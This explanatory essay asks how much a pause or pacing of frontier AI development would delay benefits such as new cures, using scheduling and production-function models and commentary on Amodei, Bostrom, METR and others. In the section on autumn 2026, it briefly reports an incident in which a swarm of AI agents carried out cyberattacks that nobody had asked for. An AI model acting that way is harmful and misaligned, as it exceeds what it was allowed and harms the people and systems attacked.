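# Does Faster Frontier AI Development Bring AI's Promised Benefits Sooner?

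## The claim that delay at the frontier costs lives

AI developers release new models every few months. People in the field call the most capable models in existence at a given time the *frontier*, including models that developers have trained but not released. Many people who build or study AI expect great things of it, above all in medicine, where they hope it will find cures sooner than human researchers would alone. Some of them conclude that slower progress in AI would delay those cures, and that people would die in the meantime who would otherwise have lived.

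The conclusion matters for policy because developers and governments are now discussing whether to deliberately slow frontier development. A *pause* would temporarily stop the training of more capable models, while *pacing* would let it continue at a slower rate. People propose both because they fear what more capable systems might do. Whether that fear is well founded is a separate question from how much slowing down would harm patients, which depends on how much a delay at the frontier would delay their treatment.

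Much of the hope rests on what Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, called *powerful AI* in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He meant AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. "The Adolescence of Technology", his later essay about risks, describes the earlier essay as a picture of a civilisation that had dealt with the dangers and was using powerful AI to make enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development.

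The *capability date* is when an AI model can first do the work that a given benefit requires, and the *delivery date* is when people first receive that benefit. For example, if a model can first design a working drug for some disease in 2028 and patients first take the drug in 2036, the capability date is 2028 and the delivery date is 2036. A pause directly affects the capability date, but the number of lives saved depends on the delivery date.

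### The argument in premises

Those who say that delay costs lives seldom spell out how the two dates hang together. Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. The benefit needs a capability that no model yet has.
2. Nothing else would hold the benefit up for longer than the missing capability does.
3. Every later step moves by the same amount as the capability date.

A year's delay at the frontier therefore postpones the benefit by a year. In the example, the design comes in 2029 and patients get the drug in 2037.

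The argument is strong if its premises hold, but each premise is an empirical claim that may be true for one benefit and false for another. The first fails wherever there is a *capability overhang*, meaning that existing models could already help people in ways nobody yet uses them for. If a 2026 model could design the drug but no laboratory has used it to do so, holding back the 2028 model does these patients no harm.

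The need for *complementary inputs* counts against the second premise. These are the other things intelligence needs to produce a result, such as laboratory data, trial patients, electricity and legal permission. If the disease is rare and hospitals cannot enrol enough trial patients before 2031, the design can slip from 2028 to 2030 without delaying the drug's arrival. Project planners call this room for delay *slack*. The related term *marginal returns to intelligence* refers to how much more people achieve, and how much sooner, when they add intelligence and change nothing else. Where those returns are low, a lack of AI capability is not the main thing delaying the benefit.

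The third premise depends on the *diffusion lag*, the time between when a technology becomes available and when it is widely and productively used. If the lag stays at eight years, a delay in the capability delays delivery by the same amount. If the lag shrinks because hospitals and regulators prepare during the wait, delivery is delayed by less. If it grows, for example because a funder loses patience and leaves, delivery is delayed by more. The *pass-through* is the ratio of the delay in delivery to the delay in capability. The simple form of the argument assumes a pass-through of 1.

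### Who argues this way

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the bluntest version of this claim in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023. He wrote that any deceleration of AI would cost lives, and that it is a form of murder when people die because an AI that could have saved them was prevented from existing. The manifesto is largely a list of beliefs, and Andreessen does not explain how an AI model would come to save patients' lives.

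The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more careful version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation. Waiting is also deadly, he writes, because without superintelligence 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other tragedies. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who already exist rather than those who might exist later, and for existing people a few years matter a great deal. But for many settings of his timing model, the best course is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means approaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

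At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. To attribute all of those deaths to a year's delay, one must assume, in addition to the three premises, that AI would end every death, including those from accidents and old age, and end them all at once. Bostrom's model comes close to assuming this, because the yearly risk of death drops to a much lower level as soon as a launch succeeds. That simplification is reasonable for comparing the risks of launching and waiting, but the model provides no evidence about pass-through, because the answer is built into its assumptions.

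In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure came just a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. His story shows how much it can matter for a treatment to reach patients a few years sooner, but it doesn't establish what held up the cure for his father's disease. More intelligence might have saved his father if researchers still lacked the idea for the cure, but perhaps not if they were waiting for trial results.

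### The turn of autumn 2026

Amodei tells the story in an essay that asks for a slowdown. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next AI. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. In 2023 he thought a slowdown made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about making strong ones safe. He now writes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

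His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement that also includes authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

In the same essay, Amodei says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and promises that under pacing "progress will still seem fast". The two statements are compatible, but they are in some tension with the simple argument against delay. If each year of delay at the frontier delayed cures by a year, an extra year or two would, by his own forecast, do grave harm to the sick. He would probably reply that safety justifies the delay. His forecast also spans five years, so a delay of the size he discusses would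 fall within its uncertainty and might be hard to detect afterwards.

Sam Altman, who heads the rival developer OpenAI, replied on 12 September, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Reece remarks that the two men agree on little. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Amodei wanted a waiver from American antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). By the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted laboratories to agree to limit how intelligent their systems become and to put safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

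None of this means Amodei supports a pause. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three grounds: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The benefits are therefore still part of his case, though he does not say how large a part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds it frustrating that Amodei opens with AI's great potential and asserts it more than he argues for it.

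The sequel also contains concrete measures. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself and has put off one pretraining run (the first and largest stage of a model's training) by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how far each measure would move the frontier:

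| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, during which research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, and the uncertainty is large. Lifland also writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause as soon as possible and so has some reason to find gentler measures weak. Still, the figures show that the length of a measure is a poor guide to how long it delays capabilities, a point often missed in the debate about lives. A waiting period can delay them by more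 than its own length, because it applies again to each improved model, while a postponed training run can delay them by far less. Multiplying Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day by six weeks would attribute some 7 million deaths to Anthropic's postponement. Using Lifland's two to three days instead gives 340,000 to 510,000, even if one accepts all three premises and assumes that AI would end all death.

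Others dispute this trade-off. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, holds that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. That is mainly a judgement about danger, but Grace adds that if society stopped AI development, the risk of its not restarting for an extremely long time would be low. This matters for the benefits because a permanent pause would deny a cure to everyone now alive rather than postpone it. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the case for pacing as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". If that is right, some slowing would bring the benefits sooner, and the pass-through would be negative.

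### Slower than what?

Any statement about delay needs a baseline, and in 2026 the baseline changed. Staff at METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Halving the present pace would therefore roughly restore the earlier one, which few people called slow at the time.

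Halving the pace of AI development would not undo the progress already made. Suppose that in October 2025 a capability was five years away at the old pace, and so was due in October 2030. If the next year brought two years' worth of progress, three years' worth remained in October 2026. At the doubled pace, that takes eighteen months and the capability arrives in April 2028. At half that pace, it takes three years and the capability arrives in October 2029. This is eighteen months later than on the fast path, but a year earlier than anyone extrapolating in 2025 would have expected. Both comparisons are correct, and a person who says that halving the pace causes an eighteen-month delay has chosen the fast path as the baseline, perhaps without noticing.

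The factor of two is uncertain. The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up since October 2025 at a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If the true factor is 1.4, halving the pace would slow progress to 0.7 times its old rate, but if it is 2.9, progress would still be nearly 1.5 times as fast as before the speed-up. Outsiders cannot easily narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The case for a sustained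 speed-up also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate, a reading that the internal models rule out.

This measurement is also an uncertain guide to medicine, because much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Lorica notes that nobody knows how well that evidence carries over to messier real-world work. Progress in the capabilities that a particular cure needs may have sped up by less than the index did.

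The doubled pace is not a steady state either. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be speeding up researchers' labour to produce the doubling. Capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so methods must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour, and if the two matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. If AI keeps raising that figure, progress accelerates again, and a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. On such a path, a fixed delay holds back more capability with each month that passes, though the effect on patients still depends on the second and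 third premises. Cotra's estimate is a reason for caution about those premises, because even in AI research, where work moves at the speed of computers, ten times the labour yields only about twice the progress.

In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, a forum post from 1 September, Charlie Guthmann (2026) asked how much benefit the world would lose per unit of time if developers stopped frontier training or paced it heavily. Guthmann wanted estimates over one year, five years and longer, for both economic growth and capabilities, in a world that keeps improving the tools and companies built around existing models. Guthmann called this an important question "that I haven't seen great analysis on" and admitted that it was "sort of vague". Lifland's estimates, three months later, partly answer the question for capabilities, but they go no further than the date a capability arrives.

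## How much of a delay is passed on

When an AI capability comes late, how much later patients get their treatment depends on that step's slack, which is how far it can slip without delaying the whole programme. If it has no slack, the programme is late by the same length, unless people can do the later steps faster than planned. This is the rule in *Best Practice 7*, part of a guide by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

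Suppose a capability has *s* years of slack and arrives *d* years late. If nothing else changes, the pass-through is zero for any delay up to *s*, and (*d* − *s*)/*d* for a longer one.

### A formula for the delivery date

Four quantities are enough for a simple model:

**delivery date = max(F + r, C) + L**

Here F is the capability date, r is the research time still needed after it, C is the date when the other inputs are ready, and L is the time taken by the remaining steps. The formula takes a maximum because those steps can't start until the research is done and the other inputs are ready. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* says that, in projects generally, the latest of the merging paths determines when work can continue.

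Suppose a model can first design a drug for a rare disease in 2027, and chemists need one more year to make it and test it in the laboratory. The drug is then ready for trials in 2028, but hospitals won't have found enough patients until 2030. Trials, approval and first supply take another five years, so delivery comes in 2035. The capability has two years of slack, meaning it could arrive as late as 2029 without delaying delivery. The table also shows what happens if the hospitals are ready in 2027.

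| Other inputs ready (C) | Delay to the capability | Research finished (F + r) | Delivery | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | none | 2028 | 2035 | |
| 2030 | 1 year | 2029 | 2035 | 0 |
| 2030 | 3 years | 2031 | 2036 | 1/3 |
| 2027 | none | 2028 | 2033 | |
| 2027 | 1 year | 2029 | 2034 | 1 |

The figure of one third is an average over three years of delay. Only the third year makes these patients wait longer, and it adds a full year to their wait. If a government has already paused for two years, a third year would therefore have a pass-through of 1, even though the average over the whole pause is only one third.

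Speeding up AI development can bring benefits forward by less than an equal slowdown would delay them. If the hospitals are ready in 2030, getting the capability before 2027 does not bring the drug forward, while finding the trial patients by 2028 brings it forward by two years. If the hospitals are ready in 2027, getting the capability one year earlier brings delivery forward by one year, to 2032, but getting it even earlier adds nothing because the research would then have to wait for the hospitals. Someone can therefore consistently believe that slowing the frontier would hurt patients and that speeding it up would barely help them.

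### Why a long lag does not make delay harmless

A long lag for trials and approval does not reduce the share of a delay that is passed on. The formula adds L to both the original date and the delayed one, so it drops out of the difference. In the table, L is five years in every row, yet the pass-through ranges from 0 to 1. Even with a lag of twenty years, a one-year delay would move delivery from 2048 to 2049 if hospitals were ready in 2027. The pass-through is lower when another input is ready later than the research.

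*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) models a one-year pause in science as a whole, rather than in AI. In the model, the pause doesn't affect incomes or health for many years, because discoveries take time to become technologies and spread. Growth then dips for a single year and returns to its old rate, but incomes stay about 0.25% lower in every later year than they would have been without the pause.

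Clancy assumes that scientific and technological progress raises incomes by 1% a year, so the 0.25% loss from a one-year pause in science would put incomes about three months behind. He also attributes about 56% of the yearly rise in life expectancy to science, so the same pause would put health a little under seven months behind. Even stopping all science for a year would therefore pass on about a quarter of the delay to income and a little over half to health, because other sources of improvement continue. These assumptions come from past trends and may not fit a technology that changes how research works.

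A long lag does reduce the expected loss in one way. The delay is just as long, but there is more time for something else to make the benefit irrelevant. Clancy assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends are no longer a guide, for instance through transformative AI or a catastrophe. On that assumption, a forecast of a loss twenty years away has about a two-thirds chance of still applying by then.

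### When the other inputs depend on AI

So far C has been a fixed date. But AI might help hospitals find trial patients, or run the laboratories that produce the data. If that help has to come from models that don't exist yet, a delay at the frontier makes C later too, and some of the slack disappears.

Suppose that each year of delay to the capability also makes the hospitals ready for the trial six months later. In the example, a one-year delay moves C from the start of 2030 to the middle of that year, and patients get the drug in mid-2035 instead of at the start of 2035. The pass-through is one half, even though the hospitals are still the last to be ready. It stays at one half for delays of up to four years, after which the research is ready later than the hospitals. If C moves one for one with the capability, the pass-through is 1 from the first day of delay. If hospitals can get the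 same help from existing models, C doesn't move and the slack remains.

Real projects have many such links. *Activity networks determine project performance* (Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues, 2022) examined 323 schedules from 77 construction projects worth more than $10 billion in total. The *critical path* is the longest chain of steps from start to finish, and by definition its steps have no slack. The study found that this chain makes up a smaller share of a schedule as the schedule grows. When the number of steps rises tenfold, the share falls to an estimated sixth of its previous value. The size of the critical path also did not predict how widely delays spread.

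How often one step passed its delay on to the next was a better guide. A delay passes from one step to the next when it is longer than the spare time between them. If each late step makes, on average, fewer than one other step late, delays die out. In projects below that threshold, fewer than 1% of steps overran by more than their spare time. In projects above it, the share ranged from near zero to 15%. The finding is compatible with the formula, because the latest input still determines when work can continue at every point where paths merge. But it suggests that an analyst who finds spare time at one obvious bottleneck, such as trial enrolment, should also check what else is waiting for the capability. The percentages don't carry over to drug programmes, which are very different from construction schedules.

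### When nobody knows the dates

Nobody knows F or C to the year, and this uncertainty can change the pass-through even when the best guesses leave plenty of slack. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the research finishes in 2028, as before, and a 30% chance that it finishes in 2032. The trial patients are ready in 2030 either way. A one-year delay to the research doesn't delay delivery in the first case, but delays it by a full year in the second. The expected delay in delivery is 0.3 years, so the pass-through is 0.3. Using only the best guess of 2028 would have given a pass-through of zero.

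For a delay too short to change which input comes last, this holds generally:

**expected pass-through ≈ probability that F + r is later than C**

A delay to the capability postpones delivery by the whole delay when the capability and the research that follows it are the last to be ready, and otherwise not at all. The average postponement is therefore the delay multiplied by the probability that they are last. Operations researchers call this probability a criticality index. *Approximating the Criticality Indices of the Activities in PERT Networks* defines the index of a path as the probability that it takes at least as long as every other path. (PERT is a method for planning projects whose steps have uncertain lengths.) A single step's index is the sum of the indices of all the paths that contain it.

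The approximation gets worse as the delay grows, because a long delay can use up slack that would fully absorb a short one. In the same example, a three-year delay postpones the benefit by one year with a probability of 70% and by three years with a probability of 30%. The average is 1.6 years, so just over half of the delay is passed on.

A project is also more likely to be late when it depends on more inputs. In an example from GAO, two tests must both finish before a building can open, and each has a 60% chance of being on time. The chance that both are on time is 36%, and with a third such test it falls to 22%. In February 2011, the US Coast Guard had 57 steps converging on one milestone for a new ship, while its latest programme review had identified a single risk. If each step had been 99% likely to be on time, independently of the others, the chance of meeting the milestone would have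 been about 56%.

Benefits that need many inputs will tend to arrive later than the likely date of each input would suggest. The more inputs a benefit needs, the less likely it is that AI capability will be the last to arrive. If a cure needs an AI capability and three other things, all equally uncertain and independent, each has a one-in-four chance of coming last, so a short delay to the capability would delay the cure by a quarter as much on average. That fraction is higher if the AI capability is more likely than the others to come last.

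Planners can estimate such effects by simulation. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* describes how auditors did this for a veterans' medical centre in Las Vegas. They interviewed 14 experts, attached 20 risks to a schedule of 6,098 steps, and simulated the project with randomly varying durations. They then calculated how many days the project would save without each risk. The same method would estimate how much of an AI delay is passed on, by comparing simulated delivery dates with and without the delay.

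The hospital also shows how inaccurate such estimates can be. The official deadline was 29 August 2011. The auditors' simulation gave even odds of completion by 1 March 2012, and the hospital was completed on 14 December 2011. The auditors were right that the deadline was unrealistic, but they were too pessimistic by about two and a half months, even though all the steps in the project were known. Planners would have to guess most of the steps for a cure that depends on a model nobody has trained yet.

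### Benefits that grow gradually

Doctors take up a new treatment over years, so a single delivery date describes the first patient's wait better than a whole population's. The benefit lost to a delay is the gap between the original adoption curve and one that starts later.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws the value of human life at each moment as a curve over humanity's whole future, so that the area under it is the total value. A delay moves the curve to the right. If the delay is short and the end date stays fixed, the loss is roughly the curve's final height minus its present height, multiplied by the length of the delay. The curve's shape between those two points has almost no effect on the loss.

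The same reasoning applies to a drug. Suppose the number of people taking it rises steadily from zero in 2033 to one million in 2043 and then stays there. If everything happens a year later, the number of people taking the drug is never more than 100,000 below what it would have been. But that gap lasts about ten years and adds up to one million patient-years, the same loss as a year without the drug at full use. If adoption took twenty years, the gap would be half as large but last twice as long, so slower adoption spreads out the loss without reducing it.

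This holds only if the drug stays in use long enough to reach its ceiling. If a better treatment replaces it at the start of 2038, with or without the delay, the loss is about 450,000 patient-years, because the drug never reaches most of the people it could have helped. Delaying a benefit loses less if something else replaces it soon after it arrives.

### A one-off shift and a lasting slowdown

Ord distinguishes a *delay* from a *slow-down*, though people often discuss a pause and a slower rate of progress as if they differed only in degree. A delay moves the whole future trajectory later by a fixed amount, while a slow-down stretches it, so that it falls further and further behind the original. The effect of a lasting slow-down therefore grows with the length of the future, while the loss from a delay grows only insofar as a longer future reaches a higher level of value.

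In the long run, a one-year delay lowers incomes far less than a permanent slowdown in growth does. If incomes grow by 2% a year, a one-year delay leaves people about 2% poorer at any later date. If growth instead falls to 1% for good, they are about 9% poorer after ten years and 39% poorer after fifty. Anyone who uses the figures for permanently slower growth to argue against a temporary measure has to explain why growth would never recover.

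A temporary slowdown amounts to a shift in the end. In two years at half speed, developers make one year's progress. If they then return to the normal speed, they remain one year behind. Capabilities that were already close lose less than that:

| Time to the capability at normal speed | Delay from a one-year pause | Delay from two years at half speed | Delay from half speed for good |
|---|---|---|---|
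| 6 months | 1 year | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 5 years | 1 year | 1 year | 5 years |

So a pause and a temporary slowdown can both set the frontier back a year but have different effects on the patients whose cure is nearest. With two years of slack, only the five-year delay in the last column would affect patients, and they would wait three years longer.

Halving the effort put into AI research can also cause a shorter delay than halving the speed of progress. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the last stretch of AI development, from systems that automate machine learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. In the paper's calibration, this stretch takes 18 months when a laboratory uses half of its computing power for capability research. Cutting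 that share to a quarter lengthens it to 22.1 months, while halving the speed of progress would lengthen it to 36.

In Gan's scenario, halving the computing power spent on research less than doubles the time needed, for two reasons. First, Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so half the power gives about 71% of the speed. That alone would stretch 18 months to about 25 and a half. Second, the laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing, so it reaches the later stages with more computing power than it would have had on the fast path. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Still, halving computing power causes a shorter delay than halving research speed, so anyone who puts "half" into the delivery formula should first establish which is being halved.

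### Moving one technology or moving everything

People who argue for faster progress often say that science and technology have made lives longer and richer, so reaching next year's level a year sooner must be good. Ord examines this argument in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, a 2024 essay published by the research group Forethought. He imagines a burst of progress that moves everything forward by a year, including science, the economy, culture and moral norms. He notes that if only some areas moved forward, the others might hold them back.

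In the delivery formula, moving everything means changing F and C together. If both come a year later in the first example, patients get the drug in 2036 instead of 2035, despite the two years of slack. If only F comes a year later, they still get it in 2035. The historical record of progress in general, even if entirely accurate, is therefore weak evidence of how much harm delaying one technology would do.

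It also doesn't settle whether bringing everything forward is good. If humanity will end on a fixed date, for example when the sun burns out, advancing everything by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with a year at the final, perhaps much higher, quality. But if progress causes the end, say through a technology that proves lethal soon after its discovery, the end also comes a year sooner and humanity loses a year. In the Forethought essay, Ord stresses that he isn't arguing against progress, only that its advocates have left this question out. His sums cover everyone who will ever live, but a patient who dies during a delay gains nothing from a later end to civilisation.

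Ord uses the term *differential progress* for advancing some areas relative to others. In the drug example, that could mean recruiting trial patients while frontier development is delayed, which would bring treatment forward by up to two years if the capability still arrived on time. But someone who expects rapid AI-driven progress would object to treating AI as one area among many. If AI will soon do much of the work in laboratories, hospitals and factories, then delaying it delays almost everything, and C moves later along with F. Much of the disagreement about pass-through is over how many of the other inputs more intelligence could speed up.

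## Marginal returns to intelligence and the inputs it needs

An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much when it has run out of planes. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei uses this example to introduce the marginal returns to intelligence. He wants people to ask, for any task, which other inputs it needs and which of them would limit it once intelligence is plentiful.

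### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei expects the truth to lie between two extreme views of what AI smarter than people could achieve, and to differ from task to task. One view is that such AI would keep improving itself and solve every scientific and practical problem within seconds or days. He objects that hardware takes time to build and biological experiments take time to run. The other is that it would add very little, because missing data and social obstacles already limit how fast progress can be made. He finds this equally implausible, because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress, especially if they could direct experiments as well as analyse results.

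His guess at what limits intelligence has five items:

| Limit | Amodei's example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed speed, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies that attract one another move chaotically, and even a very powerful AI could predict their paths only slightly further ahead. |
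| Constraints from humans | Regulation and misplaced fears have reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. |

Chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead because small errors grow quickly. If an error in a forecast grows tenfold every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only three days.

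Amodei thinks most of these limits are firmer in the short run than in the long run. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, help build a bigger particle accelerator, or improve the system of clinical trials. He expects other inputs to limit intelligence heavily at first, but he thinks that intelligence then "increasingly routes around the other factors", except for the laws of physics. He says the key question is how fast and in what order this happens, and he answers it with guesses for each field.

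He also offers three signs that a field has high returns to intelligence: the same few people make repeated discoveries, they could have made many of them years earlier, and they often make them without massive funding. From these signs, he concludes that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more. The signs are suggestive, but people who make repeated discoveries may also have the best laboratories and colleagues, which would explain part of their success.

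Amodei names the economist Tyler Cowen as someone who has raised the pessimistic view. In a reply on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, Cowen agreed with much of the essay but thought human imperfections and present institutions and laws would hold progress back more than Amodei expects. Neither of them measures how large this effect is.

### Before and after powerful AI

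The essay treats two questions as one: how much people gain when powerful AI first arrives, and how much they gain from still more capable AI after that. Each matters separately for how much people lose from delay.

Amodei expects most of the benefits he describes within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of powerful AI, so each year of delay to its arrival would delay the benefits by a year. This follows from his assumption that the 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives. He doesn't argue that the period couldn't be shorter if powerful AI arrived later.

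Some of his limits do suggest that a delay in powerful AI would push back the whole period by the same amount. If only a powerful AI can design a series of animal experiments, the series starts later and takes just as long. But people can work on other limits, such as the rules for trials or a lack of good data, while they wait for the AI, which would make the delay in benefits shorter than the delay in AI.

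Once powerful AI has arrived, the same limits reduce the value of anything smarter. If it already designs more good experiments than all the world's laboratories can run, a smarter model would choose somewhat better experiments, but they would still have to wait for the same laboratories. So someone who accepts Amodei's framework can consistently believe that a year's delay in AI development just before powerful AI arrives would delay the benefits to patients by about a year, and that the same delay just afterward would set them back much less.

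### A worked example

A *production function* is a formula for how much people can produce from given inputs. Let A be the amount of intelligence available, X the amount of another input, such as laboratory capacity, and Y the amount of research that gets done each year:

**Y = 1/(0.5/A + 0.5/X)**

| Intelligence (A) | Other input (X) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
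| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| unlimited | 1 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2 | 3.92 |

Increasing intelligence tenfold, from A = 0.1 to 1, raises output more than fivefold. The next tenfold increase raises output by 82%, and the one after that by 9%. Beyond A = 100, further increases in intelligence can add at most 1% to output, while doubling the number of laboratories nearly doubles it. The formula is the same in every row, and the return to intelligence falls because there is more intelligence per laboratory.

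How quickly it falls depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily people can use one input in place of another. In this formula it is 0.5. If intelligence becomes 1% cheaper relative to laboratory capacity, a research institute looking for the cheapest mix will use about 0.5% more intelligence for each unit of capacity. An elasticity of zero means that the inputs only work in fixed proportions, like one pilot to one plane. Below 1, output has a ceiling however much of one input people add, and at 1 or above it has none. The next table keeps X at 1 and gives both inputs equal weight:

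| Elasticity of substitution | Output at A = 10 | Output at A = 100 | Output with unlimited A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | no ceiling |

Two people who agree exactly about how capable AI will become can therefore disagree enormously about what it will achieve.

The example also gives a pass-through. Suppose researchers would work on a cure in any case, and AI only makes them faster. If AI arrives a year late, they still spend that year working at the old speed. With a new speed of 1.82 instead of 1, they fall behind by 0.82 years of work at the old speed, and once AI arrives they need 0.45 years to catch up. The cure comes a little over five months late. In general, provided that the project is still unfinished when AI arrives:

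**pass-through = 1 − old speed / new speed**

If A = 10 stands for powerful AI, delaying its arrival has a pass-through of 0.45, and delaying the later step from A = 10 to A = 100 has one of 0.08. A tenfold speed-up, such as Amodei expects for major discoveries in biology, gives a pass-through of 0.9. If people can't do the work at all without the new capability, the old speed is zero and the pass-through is 1.

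All of this holds X fixed, but AI may supply more of X. Suppose that laboratory capacity grows with the square root of intelligence, because AI designs better equipment and runs robots. At A = 10, capacity is then 3.2 and output is 4.8. At A = 100, capacity is 10 and output is 18. Each further tenfold increase in intelligence more than triples output, although the elasticity is still 0.5. But laboratories take time to build, so the return to intelligence could be low this year and high over ten years. Even if the return is low this year, a delay could do harm if the people building the laboratories need a model that doesn't exist yet.

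### How much faster research could go

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, turns Amodei's phrase into a model of research. He treats a research project as a collection of tasks. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress. The result depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how good they are at those tasks, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. In his main example, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is again 0.5.

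About a third of research spending in rich countries goes to things other than labour. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. Machine tasks would no longer limit research, and that alone would make it 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could also use the money it saved to hire more people, which gives another factor of 1.5. If AI could do only half of the machine tasks, and the laboratory needed microscopes, accelerators and buildings for the rest, infinite intelligence would make research only 1.44 times as fast.

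Progress speeds up far more when AI takes over tasks that people do now. The table adds the pass-through for research that would go on without the new capability:

| What AI can do, with unlimited ability | Speed of research | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the present machine tasks | 1.44 times | 0.31 |
| All present machine tasks | 2.25 times | 0.56 |
| These and a quarter of the human tasks | 4 times | 0.75 |
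| These and 90% of the human tasks | 225 times | above 0.99 |

In this example, AI must take over about half of the human tasks before a tenfold speed-up is possible, however intelligent the AI is. If it takes over 60% of them, a tenfold speed-up requires machines to become about 100 times as productive. At 80%, about ten times is enough. These figures describe the initial speed-up, which fades over time where each discovery makes the next one harder.

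The most direct evidence on whether 0.5 is a reasonable figure is a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who estimated the elasticity separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found about 0.5 in the median field and less than 1 in all of them. However, they compared teams of different people, and comparing laboratories with better or worse machines might give a different answer. A more informal argument comes from Jones's own work. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economists have not come to understand the economy nearly that much faster.

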